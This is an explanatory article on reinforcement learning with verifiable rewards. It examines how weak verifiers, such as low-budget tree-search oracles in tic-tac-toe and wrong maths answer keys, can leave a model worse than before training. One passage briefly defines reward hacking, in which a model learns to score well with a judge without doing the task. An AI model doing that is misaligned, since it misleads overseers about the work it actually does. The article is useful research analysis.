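# When a weak verifier makes a model worse than before training: search oracles, misleading rewards and damage outside the training task

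## How a verifier trains a model and how a search reaches a verdict

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The model writes an output, a program checks it, and the result becomes a reward that makes similar outputs more or less likely. The program may compare the answer to a maths problem with an answer key, run generated code against a set of tests, or determine whether a move in a board game was good. Any program or model that does this checking is called a verifier. The rewards cost little and need no human labelling. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that researchers widely assumed such rewards would be hard to game.

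Verifiers make mistakes. A checker that matches strings can reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and an incomplete set of tests can pass a broken program. In some experiments, training against a poor verifier left the model worse than the base model, which is the same model before that training. The first version of *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, in which a small model learned tic-tac-toe from a game search that used too few simulated games to reach each verdict. Researchers disagree about how much error it takes to cause this harm, and some doubt that the amount of error is the right thing to measure. Both questions depend on what a verdict does inside the training loop.

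### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of training into four steps. The model writes several outputs for a prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. The verifier scores each output. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model's parameters to make above-average outputs more probable and below-average outputs less probable. Training never supplies a correct answer. It can only change the probability of outputs that the model already produces some of the time, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if every attempt fails and the verifier correctly identifies the failures.

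Much of the recent work makes the comparison with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard algorithm before it, PPO, needed a second model of similar size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of output i is

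$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the output up, a negative one pushes it down, and the size sets how hard the push is.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times. Answers A and B are right, and C and D are wrong. A correct verifier gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B have an advantage of +1, and C and D have −1.

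If the verifier wrongly accepts C and its other verdicts stay the same, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The advantage of C is then (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58, so training makes a wrong answer more likely. The table also shows the opposite mistake, in which the verifier wrongly rejects A and judges the other three correctly.

| Output | All verdicts correct | C wrongly accepted | A wrongly refused |
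|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| B (right) | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| C (wrong) | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| D (wrong) | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

(Software that divides by the sample standard deviation produces somewhat smaller numbers with the same signs.)

The flipped verdict also changes the push on outputs that the verifier judged correctly. When the verifier wrongly accepts C, the push on the right answers falls by almost half because the average they are compared with rises, and D becomes the only output pushed down. When the verifier wrongly rejects A, training pushes that right answer down exactly as hard as the two wrong ones.

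A verifier's mistake can also remove the training signal instead of reversing it. If A had been the only right answer and the verifier had rejected it, all four rewards and all four advantages would be 0, and the group would contribute no update. The effect of one wrong verdict therefore depends on the other rewards in the group. Gupta and Joshi point out that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier is correct.

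A bad verdict affects the whole output, because GRPO with a single reward per output, as *DeepSeekMath* sets it out, gives every token (a word or a piece of one) the same advantage. If a model reasons for a page before it answers, one verdict on the last line makes the whole page more or less likely. To limit drift, the GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the model as it stood when the reinforcement learning began. Yuan and colleagues turned this penalty off in their main experiments. Their very small learning rate (it peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁷) and short run of 100 updates still limited drift, but nothing in the reward pulled the model back towards where it started.

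### One reward per game or one per move

Each output discussed so far received one verdict, but a game of tic-tac-toe takes several moves, and a model can be rewarded for it in two ways. An outcome reward scores only the final result. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), for example, gives a model 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A process reward scores each move as the model makes it. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) writes the outcome reward as R = r(s_T), where s_T is the final state, and the process reward as a sum over the steps, R = Σ r(s_t, a_t), where s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the move.

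People want process rewards because outcome rewards assign credit poorly. If the model plays five moves and loses because the second was a blunder, an outcome reward penalizes all five. Over thousands of games these errors average out, since good moves turn up more often in won games than in lost ones, but the averaging is slow and gets slower as games get longer.

Yuan and colleagues estimate the size of the problem with a toy calculation in which a model makes T moves, each right with probability p, and wins only if all T are right. The expected learning signal is T·p(1 − p) from a process reward and T·p^T(1 − p) from an outcome reward, so the outcome reward provides p^(T−1) times as much signal as the process reward. With p = 0.9, that is about 66% as much for five moves and under 2% for forty. The calculation assumes that one wrong move means failure, which fits Sudoku better than most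 tasks, and they acknowledge that the gap shrinks to a constant factor where partial success counts.

What the process reward costs is certainty. The rules of tic-tac-toe settle who won. They do not settle whether the second move was any good, so something has to judge it, and the training swaps one verdict that cannot be wrong for up to five that can. If each verdict is wrong one time in ten, independently of the rest, then 41% of five-move games contain at least one wrong verdict. (In maths and coding the trade is less stark, because the checks on final results err as well.)

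Much earlier work used a neural network as the judge. Pronesti, Belz and Hou write in *Beyond Outcome Verification* that this leaves the reward open to "opacity, bias, and reward hacking". Reward hacking means that the model learns to score well with the judge without doing the task. Another method has the model play on from each position many times and measures how often it succeeds, but this takes a lot of computation and the estimates vary a lot. Yuan and colleagues instead took programs that solve the task and turned them into verifiers. Such a verifier is called an oracle because training treats its verdict as correct, even where the solver only approximates the right answer. Their Sudoku oracle works from the puzzle's unique solution. Their Minesweeper oracle counts the mine layouts that fit the visible board, which gives the exact probability of a mine in each square. The tic-tac-toe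 oracle in the first version was approximate because it searched by sampling possible games.

The first version applied GRPO to single moves, using a batch of 128 games from different starting positions as the "group" and comparing verdicts turn by turn across it. A move therefore competed with moves from other positions, some harder and some easier. The revised version of the paper samples four candidate moves from the same position and compares those with each other, which is a cleaner test. The first version also set the discount factor to zero, so a move's advantage depended on its own verdict and on nothing that happened later. In the process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, each token's advantage sums the normalised rewards of its own step and all later ones.

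With a discount of zero, later results can't correct a wrong verdict. If the oracle rejects a brilliant move and the model goes on to win the game with it, the win doesn't change the reward for that move. Yuan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the oracle already looks ahead, so its verdict on one move still carries long-range information. That seems right to the extent that the oracle's search is accurate.

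### How Monte Carlo tree search judges a move

Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a program to examine every possible continuation and report the true value of each move. Such an exact solver, or a much stronger one where no exact one exists, can act as a reference solver against which to check an oracle's verdicts. For most games of interest the tree of continuations is far too large to examine in full, and programs sample it instead. Monte Carlo tree search is the standard way of doing so. In the words of Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, it "combines the precision of tree search with the generality of random sampling". The search starts from the current position and repeats four steps:

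1. Select: follow moves that are already in the tree until reaching a position with at least one untried move.
2. Expand: add one of the untried moves to the tree, together with the position it leads to.
3. Simulate: play from that position to the end of the game, in the simplest version with random moves for both sides, and record the result.
4. Back up: add the result to the running totals of every position along the path, counting it as good or bad according to which player made the move there.

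One pass through all four steps is called a simulation, and the simulation budget, N, is the number of passes the search makes before it reaches a verdict. Step 3 is also called simulation, but a budget of 100 means 100 full passes. Each pass adds one game result to the totals, typically 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A move's value is the average result of the passes that went through it.

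Most of the cleverness is in the selection step. Spending every pass on the move that looks best so far would be a mistake, since a good move may have had an unlucky start, and spreading the passes evenly wastes most of them on bad moves. The usual compromise, known as UCT, picks the move with the highest score on

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n_i}}$$

where w_i is the number of wins after move i, n_i the number of passes through it, m the number of passes through the position above it, and c a constant, in theory √2. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well. The right-hand term favours moves with few tries.

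Suppose a search has made 20 passes from a position with three legal moves. Move X has won 7 of 12, move Y has won 2 of 5, and move Z has won 1 of 3. Their UCT scores are 1.29, 1.49 and 1.75, so the next pass goes to Z. Z has the worst record, but three games are very little evidence. As the passes accumulate, the right-hand term shrinks and the search uses more of its passes on the moves that keep winning.

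The encyclopedia chapter *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* notes that the averages in the basic version converge to the game-theoretic value, the result under perfect play by both sides, but that the search cannot prove it has reached that value. Convergence is guaranteed only as the search budget keeps growing. With a small budget, the averages rest on a handful of mostly random games, and the search returns its answer in the same form whether or not they have converged.

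To turn the search's values into training rewards, the first version of the paper by Yuan and colleagues gave 1 to the move with the highest value and 0 to any other move. If the search above stops after 20 passes, the values are 0.58 for X, 0.40 for Y and 0.33 for Z, so only X earns the reward. If it runs for two more passes, both through Z and both ending in wins, Z rises to 3 out of 5, or 0.60, and earns the reward instead. Because this rule discards the margin between moves, a verdict that depends on two random games has the same weight in the GRPO formula as one that ten thousand games support. The rule also forces a choice between equally good moves, unless the designer makes an exception for ties. The revised version makes such an exception for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where its oracle, an exhaustive search within set bounds, accepts every first move that lies on a shortest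 solution.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Verifier rewards it | Verifier refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | true positive | false negative |
| Output is wrong | false positive | true negative |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that earn a reward, and the false negative rate is the share of right outputs that earn none. Both rates depend on what counts as right. In a board game, a reference solver can determine this, but elsewhere it is partly the designer's choice. Gupta and Joshi observe that a rewarded answer that is correct but reached through faulty reasoning is a true positive if the designer cares about answers, and a false positive if the designer cares about reasoning.

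Youden's index, J, combines the two rates in one number. It is the rate at which right outputs earn a reward minus the rate at which wrong ones do, which is the same as

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

At J = 1 the verifier is perfect. At J = 0 right and wrong outputs earn rewards equally often, so the rewards don't distinguish them. Below 0 the verifier is misleading, because wrong outputs earn rewards more often than right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, which makes J about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, which makes J about 0.50.

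J differs from plain accuracy. If a model is right on one move in ten and the verifier rejects every move, nine verdicts in ten are correct, but J is 0. Every group then has identical rewards, so the model learns nothing. Rad and colleagues argue that the sign of J decides whether training improves a model or degrades it. However, J weights false positives and false negatives equally, and a verifier that errs at random can have the same J as one whose errors follow a pattern that a model could learn.

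### Worse than the base model, and on which tasks

Saying that a model scores "below the base model" means that it got worse, which is a stronger claim than saying that a bad verifier taught it less than a good one would have. To show this, an experimenter must give the model the same test before and after training. To blame the verifier, the experimenter also needs a run that differs only in the verifier's quality, because training can lower a score for other reasons. For example, in the revised version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, using ordinary outcome rewards and no oracle. When they tested it on telecom tasks, its success rate was 13.5%, against 20.2% for the untrained model.

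The telecom test is out of distribution, meaning its tasks are unlike those used in training. In-distribution tests use fresh examples of the training task, such as new games of tic-tac-toe. Out-of-distribution tasks can be similar to the training task or very different from it, and a drop on a similar task is a different finding from a drop on a distant one. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two English maths benchmarks and counts every other benchmark as out-of-domain, including Chinese maths problems. Yuan and colleagues trained on games and tested on maths exams, science questions, household errands in a text simulator and a mock online shop.

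Some of these tests are also small. AIME, a maths exam often used in this work, has 30 questions a year, so each question moves the score by more than three points. In the revised version, one untrained model averaged 9.5% on the 2024 exam over 32 attempts, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points between attempts. Averaging over many attempts reduces that noise, but not the chance variation between training runs. Yuan and colleagues state that the error bars on their game results reflect repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much the results of a second training run would have differed.

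## The view that a weak oracle does active harm

Yuan and colleagues claim that a weak oracle "actively harms training", which goes further than the expected result that a model learns less from a bad verifier than from a good one. A model trained with a weak oracle does worse than the base model, both at the game it trained on and on exams unrelated to the game. The researchers list oracle quality as the method's main caveat in the guide to their published code.

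### Three search budgets for one game

The evidence is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method and keeps the rest fixed. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe, using a Monte Carlo tree search to judge its moves. They varied the search's simulation budget, N, between 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations per move. The model reasoned in writing before every move and played 128 games in each of 100 updates, or 12,800 games per run. It earned a reward only when it chose the move the search valued most highly. The discount was zero and there was no KL penalty, so nothing else in the reward could offset a wrong judgment by the search.

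After training, the model played against a fixed, strong opponent that also used tree search. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so an average return of 0 is about the best a model can achieve against such an opponent.

| Model | Return when moving first | Return when moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.31 ± 0.04 | −0.35 ± 0.05 |
| Trained with N = 100 | −0.48 ± 0.06 | −0.52 ± 0.07 |
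| Trained with N = 1,000 | −0.13 ± 0.04 | −0.15 ± 0.04 |
| Trained with N = 10,000 | −0.09 ± 0.03 | −0.11 ± 0.03 |

Assuming the usual scoring of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the base model lost 31 more games than it won in every 100 when it moved first. Training with the weakest oracle, which used 100 simulations, raised that to 48. Training with 1,000 simulations cut it to 13, and 10,000 simulations improved it further only by about the size of the error bar. So the change from harm to benefit happens between 100 and 1,000 simulations, and Yuan and colleagues report no run in that range.

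They also trained a model with a plain outcome reward, which needs no search. That model scored −0.18 moving first and −0.21 moving second. The model trained with the 1,000-simulation oracle did somewhat better, and the one trained with the 100-simulation oracle did far worse. They concluded that "dense supervision from a misaligned oracle can be worse than sparse outcome supervision".

Yuan and colleagues then tested the same models, with no further training, on seven general reasoning benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH-500 and the two AIME exams contain competition problems. GPQA-Diamond contains hard multiple-choice science questions, BBH contains a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro covers a broad range of academic subjects. The table gives each score as a percentage, with the change from the base model in brackets.

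| Benchmark | Base model | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.57 | 93.84 (−0.73) | 94.66 (+0.09) | 94.74 (+0.17) |
| MATH-500 | 84.40 | 82.10 (−2.30) | 83.68 (−0.72) | 83.80 (−0.60) |
| AIME 2024 | 30.00 | 24.67 (−5.33) | 32.67 (+2.67) | 33.33 (+3.33) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.33 | 14.33 (−4.00) | 20.67 (+2.34) | 21.33 (+3.00) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.13 | 40.25 (−2.88) | 44.70 (+1.57) | 45.15 (+2.02) |
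| BBH | 88.39 | 87.21 (−1.18) | 88.82 (+0.43) | 88.96 (+0.57) |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.61 | 66.92 (−0.69) | 67.79 (+0.18) | 67.86 (+0.25) |
| Average | 60.92 | 58.47 (−2.45) | 61.86 (+0.94) | 62.17 (+1.25) |

The model trained with the weakest oracle got worse on all seven benchmarks. The other two models improved on six and got slightly worse on MATH-500. The weakest-oracle model's average loss was about twice the average gain of the model trained with the best oracle. More than half of that loss comes from the two short AIME exams, and the mean loss on the other five benchmarks is about 1.6 points.

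### How far to trust the fall

The three trained models differ only in the simulation budget, so the design isolates the effect of the oracle. Training on tic-tac-toe was not harmful in itself, because the same training with a better search improved the model. It is still unclear whether the drop at N = 100 is real and, if so, whether it reflects worse reasoning.

Luck in sampling the answers is a poor explanation for the losses, which appear on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2024 the loss was 5.3 points. The base model's score had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between runs, but the reported score is an average of ten runs, which varies less. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points for AIME 2024 and 1.8 for AIME 2025, so the losses are 1.8 and 2.2 standard errors. The same calculation gives 2.2 for GPQA-Diamond, 2.7 for MATH-500 and nearly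 5 for GSM8K. BBH and MMLU-Pro were run only once, so no spread can be calculated for them.

Luck in training is harder to rule out. Yuan and colleagues appear to have trained one model per budget, so their error bars don't cover it. The paper's other results are indirectly reassuring. They include nine models trained with three kinds of reward on three games, one of which is the N = 10,000 model above. Those nine and the N = 1,000 model all finished above the base model's average, by between 0.24 and 1.67 points. The N = 100 model was the only one of the eleven to finish below it, and it fell by more than any of the others rose. If chance in training could easily move the average by two and a half points, the other ten ought to be more scattered than they are. Still, three repeats of the N = 100 run would be better evidence than this comparison. They wouldn't need much compute, since Yuan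 and colleagues ran everything on one server with eight GPUs, and their public code includes the tic-tac-toe training script.

The paper's biggest omission is how often the oracle was wrong at each of the three budgets. It attributes the harm to an oracle that "frequently assigns misleading credit", but gives no error rate, although an exact solver to check the oracle against is easy to write for tic-tac-toe. The experiment establishes that 100 simulations were too few for this model in this game. Someone who wants to use a search oracle for chess, or even for a larger tic-tac-toe board, cannot tell from this result how many simulations they would need.

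A second missing number is the score that a player following the 100-simulation search would get against the test opponent. Yuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of positions, the expected update is initially the same as in a kind of imitation learning where the model copies its own moves that the oracle approves. A model trained this way might simply decline to the search's level of play. If the search's score were about −0.5, that would account for the game result. If it were better than the base model's −0.31, the model got worse while learning from a better player, and the explanation would have to be which of the model's moves the search approved and which it rejected.

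Some of the lost points may come from unfinished answers. On the reasoning benchmarks, the model writes out a derivation, and the testing software checks its final answer against the key. If the derivation hits a length limit before reaching an answer, the model gets no credit. Yuan and colleagues don't report a length limit, how long the answers were or how many were cut off. If training with the weak oracle made the model's answers longer, its scores would fall even if it reasoned as well as before, and they would fall most on problems with long solutions. The losses are largest on the AIME exams, which fits this explanation, but a real loss of reasoning ability would probably show there too.

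A similar but weaker doubt applies to the game results. A reply in the wrong format loses the game at once, but it presumably earned no reward under any of the three oracles, so every run should have trained the model to avoid it. Counting unfinished and malformed replies before and after training would settle the question for both sets of results.

### Noisy step rewards in Sudoku

Yuan and colleagues cite a second result against unreliable process rewards. Besides the oracle and the outcome reward, they tried a process reward that uses no solver. The model estimated how good each position was by playing on from it 100 times, in a quick mode without written reasoning. The reward for each move was the resulting change in that estimate. The comparison on their project page covers all three games. For Sudoku and Minesweeper, the figures are the percentage of puzzles the model solved completely.

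| Reward used in training | Tic-tac-toe, first / second | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −0.31 / −0.35 | 3.91 | 0.78 |
| Outcome reward | −0.18 / −0.21 | 48.44 | 3.91 |
| Process reward from the model's own playouts | −0.11 / −0.20 | 34.73 | 2.34 |
| Process reward from an oracle | −0.09 / −0.11 | 56.25 | 10.39 |

In Sudoku the playout reward did nearly 14 points worse than the outcome reward. The puzzles had 40 blank cells, and one wrong digit can make the rest unsolvable. It is easy to see why playouts would struggle. The base model solved under 4% of these puzzles even when it reasoned in writing. If its quick playouts succeed one time in a hundred, then a batch of 100 contains no success at all in 37% of cases, and the change from one estimate to the next is mostly chance. (The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration, as Yuan and colleagues don't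 report the playouts' success rate.)

This evidence supports a milder claim than the ablation does. A noisy process reward did worse than an outcome reward, but it still raised the share of puzzles the model solved from 4% to 35%. In Minesweeper, the model trained on the process reward solved fewer puzzles than the one trained on the outcome reward but got slightly more cells right, and in tic-tac-toe it was clearly better when moving first.

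In the tic-tac-toe column, the playout reward raised the model's score from −0.31 to −0.11, while the weakest oracle lowered it to −0.48. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss this comparison. Both methods drew on 100 samples, so the number of samples can't explain the difference. The playouts used the model's own moves and gave a graded reward, in proportion to how much the estimate changed. The search divided its 100 passes among the legal moves, then gave full reward to whichever move ranked highest. Either difference might matter, but no experiment in the paper tests them separately.

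### A bound on the bias

Yuan and colleagues support the ablation with a short theorem. Call g\* the average update that a perfect verifier would produce, and ĝ the average update from the approximate one. Both are gradients, that is, directions in which to change the model's parameters. The disagreement rate ε̄ is the share of the model's own moves on which the two verifiers give different verdicts. G is an upper limit on how strongly a single move can push on the parameters. (Formally, it bounds the size of the gradient of the move's log-probability.) Then

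$$\lVert \hat g - g^* \rVert \le G\,\bar\epsilon$$

The proof starts from the difference between the two updates, which is the average, over positions and moves, of each move's push multiplied by the difference between its two verdicts. This product is zero where the verdicts agree and no larger than G where they disagree, because the verdicts then differ by exactly 1. Disagreements make up a share ε̄ of the moves, so the average is at most G times ε̄.

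Yuan and colleagues add that the limit can be reached, up to a constant, if all the disagreements push in the same direction at full strength. They note that the result holds for a fixed set of positions. If the objective sums over all the moves of a game, the limit may grow with the game's length.

They describe the ablation as consistent with this bound. So it is, but the bound is a cap on the bias and does not predict a reversal. A bias of a given size might slow the learning, stop it or turn it round, depending on its direction and on the size of the true gradient. What the bound does yield, by a further deduction, is a condition under which the update is safe. Taking the inner product of the two gradients gives

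$$\hat g \cdot g^* \ge \lVert g^* \rVert \left( \lVert g^* \rVert - G\,\bar\epsilon \right)$$

The approximate update is therefore guaranteed to point in broadly the right direction only while the true gradient is larger than G times the disagreement rate. As the model masters the task, the true gradient shrinks because there is less left to correct. A disagreement rate that was safe at the start of training can become unsafe later, so the oracle needs to be more accurate as the model improves.

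Suppose a position has one right move and one wrong one, and a single parameter sets the probability p that the model picks the right move, as in Yuan and colleagues' toy calculation. The true gradient is p(1 − p), and G is the larger of p and 1 − p, so the condition requires the disagreement rate to be below the smaller of p and 1 − p. Once the model is right more than half the time, the guarantee therefore requires an oracle that errs less often than the model does. If the model is right nine times in ten, the oracle must be wrong on fewer than one in ten of the model's moves. If the model is right 99 times in 100, the limit drops to one in 100.

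That is a worst case. If the model still makes nine right moves in ten, two oracles that each misjudge 10% of its moves can have different effects. The first errs at random, misjudging one in ten right moves and one in ten wrong ones, so the update points the right way and keeps 80% of its proper size. The second judges every right move correctly but approves every wrong one, so every move earns the same reward and the expected update is zero. If the second oracle also rejects a few right moves, the update reverses.

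Of two oracles with the same disagreement rate, one can thus leave a model with most of its learning signal and the other with none. In this example the signal is proportional to Youden's index J, which is central to Rad and colleagues' theory. J is 0.8 for the first oracle and 0 for the second. The disagreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish a tolerable oracle from a ruinous one, unless it is low enough to rule out the worst case.

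The link between the theorem and the ablation is loose for other reasons too. Testing whether harm grows with the disagreement rate requires that rate at each budget, which Yuan and colleagues don't give. Their training also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. When the true gradient has become small, Adam can take steps of ordinary size in a direction that is mostly error, although the falling learning rate in these runs would have limited this towards the end. The theorem also concerns only the gradient of the training task, so it has no bearing on whether a bad update in tic-tac-toe damages performance on a maths exam.

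### What changed in the revised paper

In the revised version, Yuan and colleagues train on Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. The new abstract doesn't mention tic-tac-toe or the search budgets. It describes the method's dependence on "the availability and reliability of task oracles" as a limitation, which is much milder than the finding of active harm, so that finding rests on the first version.

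The revision also adds a case in which an approximate oracle helped. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, no program can compute the right action, so Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model as the reference and rewarded the trained model's actions by comparison with it. The trained model did better on held-out tasks than one trained with outcome rewards. The reference model will sometimes be wrong, as a 1,000-simulation search presumably is, yet training helped in both cases, so imperfection alone does not explain what went wrong at N = 100.

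A method that beats outcome rewards in that comparison does not necessarily beat the base model, because the model that fell below its starting point on the telecom tasks was trained on outcome rewards.

### Wrong answer keys in maths

The other main support for the harm view comes from maths, where the usual verifier compares the model's answer with a key. If the key is wrong, the verdict will be wrong even when the comparison is faultless. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-test reports that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones. In one such report, by Shao and colleagues, a model trained on supposedly 100% wrong answers came within 5% of the same model trained on correct ones.

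The "wrong" answers in that experiment were ones that the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had given to a set of maths problems. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of them and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, removed every "wrong" label that matched one, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

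The cleaning may have missed some correct labels, and any that remained would make the measured harm too small. If only 16.4% of the labels were right, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones about 1% of the time. However, Zhu and Kang found no errors by the automated judge in their final hand-checked sample of 100.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned set of wrong answers and, for comparison, on correct answers. Compared with training on correct answers, training on wrong ones lowered accuracy by 8.5% on AMC, another maths competition, 9.0% on MATH-500 and 10.0% on the AIME exams. When they mixed wrong labels with correct ones, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. The loss showed no sharp threshold of the kind the tic-tac-toe results might suggest, but the two curves measure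 different things. Zhu and Kang's losses are relative to training on clean data, so a model can lose 9% and still be better than it was before training.

A model trained with every label wrong still did better than the base model when it had one attempt per problem. Right answers could never earn a reward and some wrong answers did, so J was below zero, and training with such a verifier would be expected to make the model worse. The reward probably taught it something besides the answers. Zhu and Kang also trained a model with a reward for putting any answer inside the expected box, and the model trained on wrong labels did no better than that one. Much of its gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

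When given several attempts, the model trained on wrong labels did worse than the base model. Its pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries, was up to 6.1% below the base model's for k above 1, while training on clean labels raised pass@k. So the wrong labels made the first attempt slightly better but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Zhu and Kang explain this as a loop of confirmation bias. The labels were the model's own typical mistakes, so it easily matched them. Its average reward was 149% higher than with clean data, and its outputs became less varied.

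In Zhu and Kang's experiment, bad rewards also made the model's answers 5% to 24% shorter than training on clean data did. This makes it somewhat less likely that unfinished answers explain the tic-tac-toe model's lower exam scores, because they could do so only if the weak oracle had made that model write more. But the models and the errors are too different for this to settle the question.

Zhu and Kang did find one clear case of collapse. When they replaced the key with random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, accuracy ended between 6.7% and 27.8% below the base model, even though they stopped training early because trial runs had collapsed. A random key rarely matches any answer, and a group with no rewards produces no update. The GRPO formula suggests a possible explanation for the damage, which Zhu and Kang don't test. They sampled 16 answers per problem. If exactly one matches the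 random number by accident, its advantage is about +3.9, compared with +1 for each right answer in a group that is half right. The few updates that occur are therefore large and reinforce answers that matched by chance.

Zhu and Kang tried five existing methods that should in theory make GRPO more robust to such noise. With half the labels wrong, none did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary from an investment firm's research group to which Kang belongs, adds that each of the five did more than 5% worse than training on clean data on at least one benchmark. One of the methods, built to correct for label noise, requires an estimate of the error rates and assumes that errors are random, whereas these wrong labels depended on the question.

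Zhu and Kang also tested errors that were already present in a dataset. BIRD is a widely used set of questions to be translated into database queries, with answers written by people. In a random sample of 600 training examples, they found and corrected 372 (62%) that were wrong. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones. The comparison is again with clean data, so it measures the harm from ordinary human error but doesn't show that training on the original examples leaves a model worse than no training.

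## The view that an imperfect verifier is good enough

Most of the losses Zhu and Kang report are relative to training on clean data, so someone can accept them and still think an imperfect verifier is worth using. On this view, training improves the model as long as the verifier rewards right outputs more often than wrong ones, even by a small margin, and the verifier's mistakes only slow the improvement. A team could make up for a mediocre verifier with more training, and would need to worry only about one that does worse than chance. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and derive it from the GRPO update.

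### Why the sign of J sets the direction

The derivation follows a model's outputs to a single prompt and sorts them into right and wrong. Call b the share that are wrong, FPR the verifier's false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. A right output earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong one with probability FPR. The average reward is therefore

$$q = (1-b)(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + b\,\mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \mathrm{FNR} - Jb$$

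where J is Youden's index. Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The GRPO formula then gives right and wrong outputs these average advantages:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{Jb}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{J(1-b)}{\sigma}$$

The gap between them is J/σ. Errors shrink the gap, but they can't change its sign unless J itself changes sign.

To get from advantages to behaviour, suppose that one parameter, z, controls the share of wrong outputs through b = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of a wrong output at a rate of 1 − b and decreases that of a right output at a rate of b. GRPO weights these effects by the advantages, so the average push on z is

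$$b(1-b)A_{\text{wrong}} - (1-b)\,b\,A_{\text{right}} = -b(1-b)\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

A small change in z changes b by b(1 − b) times as much. With a learning rate of η, and t counting updates, the share of wrong outputs changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

If J is above 0, b falls towards 0 from any starting value below 1, so a noisy verifier and a perfect one lead to the same result. If J is 0, the average push is zero and the model drifts at random because of sampling. If J is below 0, b grows towards 1. By this account, if the 100-simulation oracle's verdicts alone made the tic-tac-toe model worse than before training, the oracle must have favoured wrong moves over right ones.

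The table applies the equation to four verifiers and a model that is wrong half the time.

| FPR | FNR | J | Average reward | Advantage gap | Rate of change of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.125η |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.41 | −0.088η |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.55 | −0.20 | +0.013η |

The three flawed verifiers give the same average reward, though one improves the model, one has no effect and one makes it worse. A developer could not tell them apart from the average reward at the start of training.

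Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many updates as a perfect one. That is a fair guide early in training, but the delay grows. Solving the equation for a J of 0.7 shows that the verifier needs about 1.5 times as many updates as a perfect one to reduce the wrong share from 50% to 10%, and about 2.6 times as many to reach 1%. When almost every output is right, a perfect verifier's rewards are almost identical, so their standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the push against the few remaining mistakes. False negatives remove this advantage by keeping the rewards varied. In the long run, the wrong share falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and only 1/t with them.

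The derivation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any correct output and equally likely to accept any incorrect one. It also applies to one prompt at a time. A verifier with a J of 0.7 over a whole dataset could have a negative J on some prompts, and the same equation predicts that the model will get worse on those prompts.

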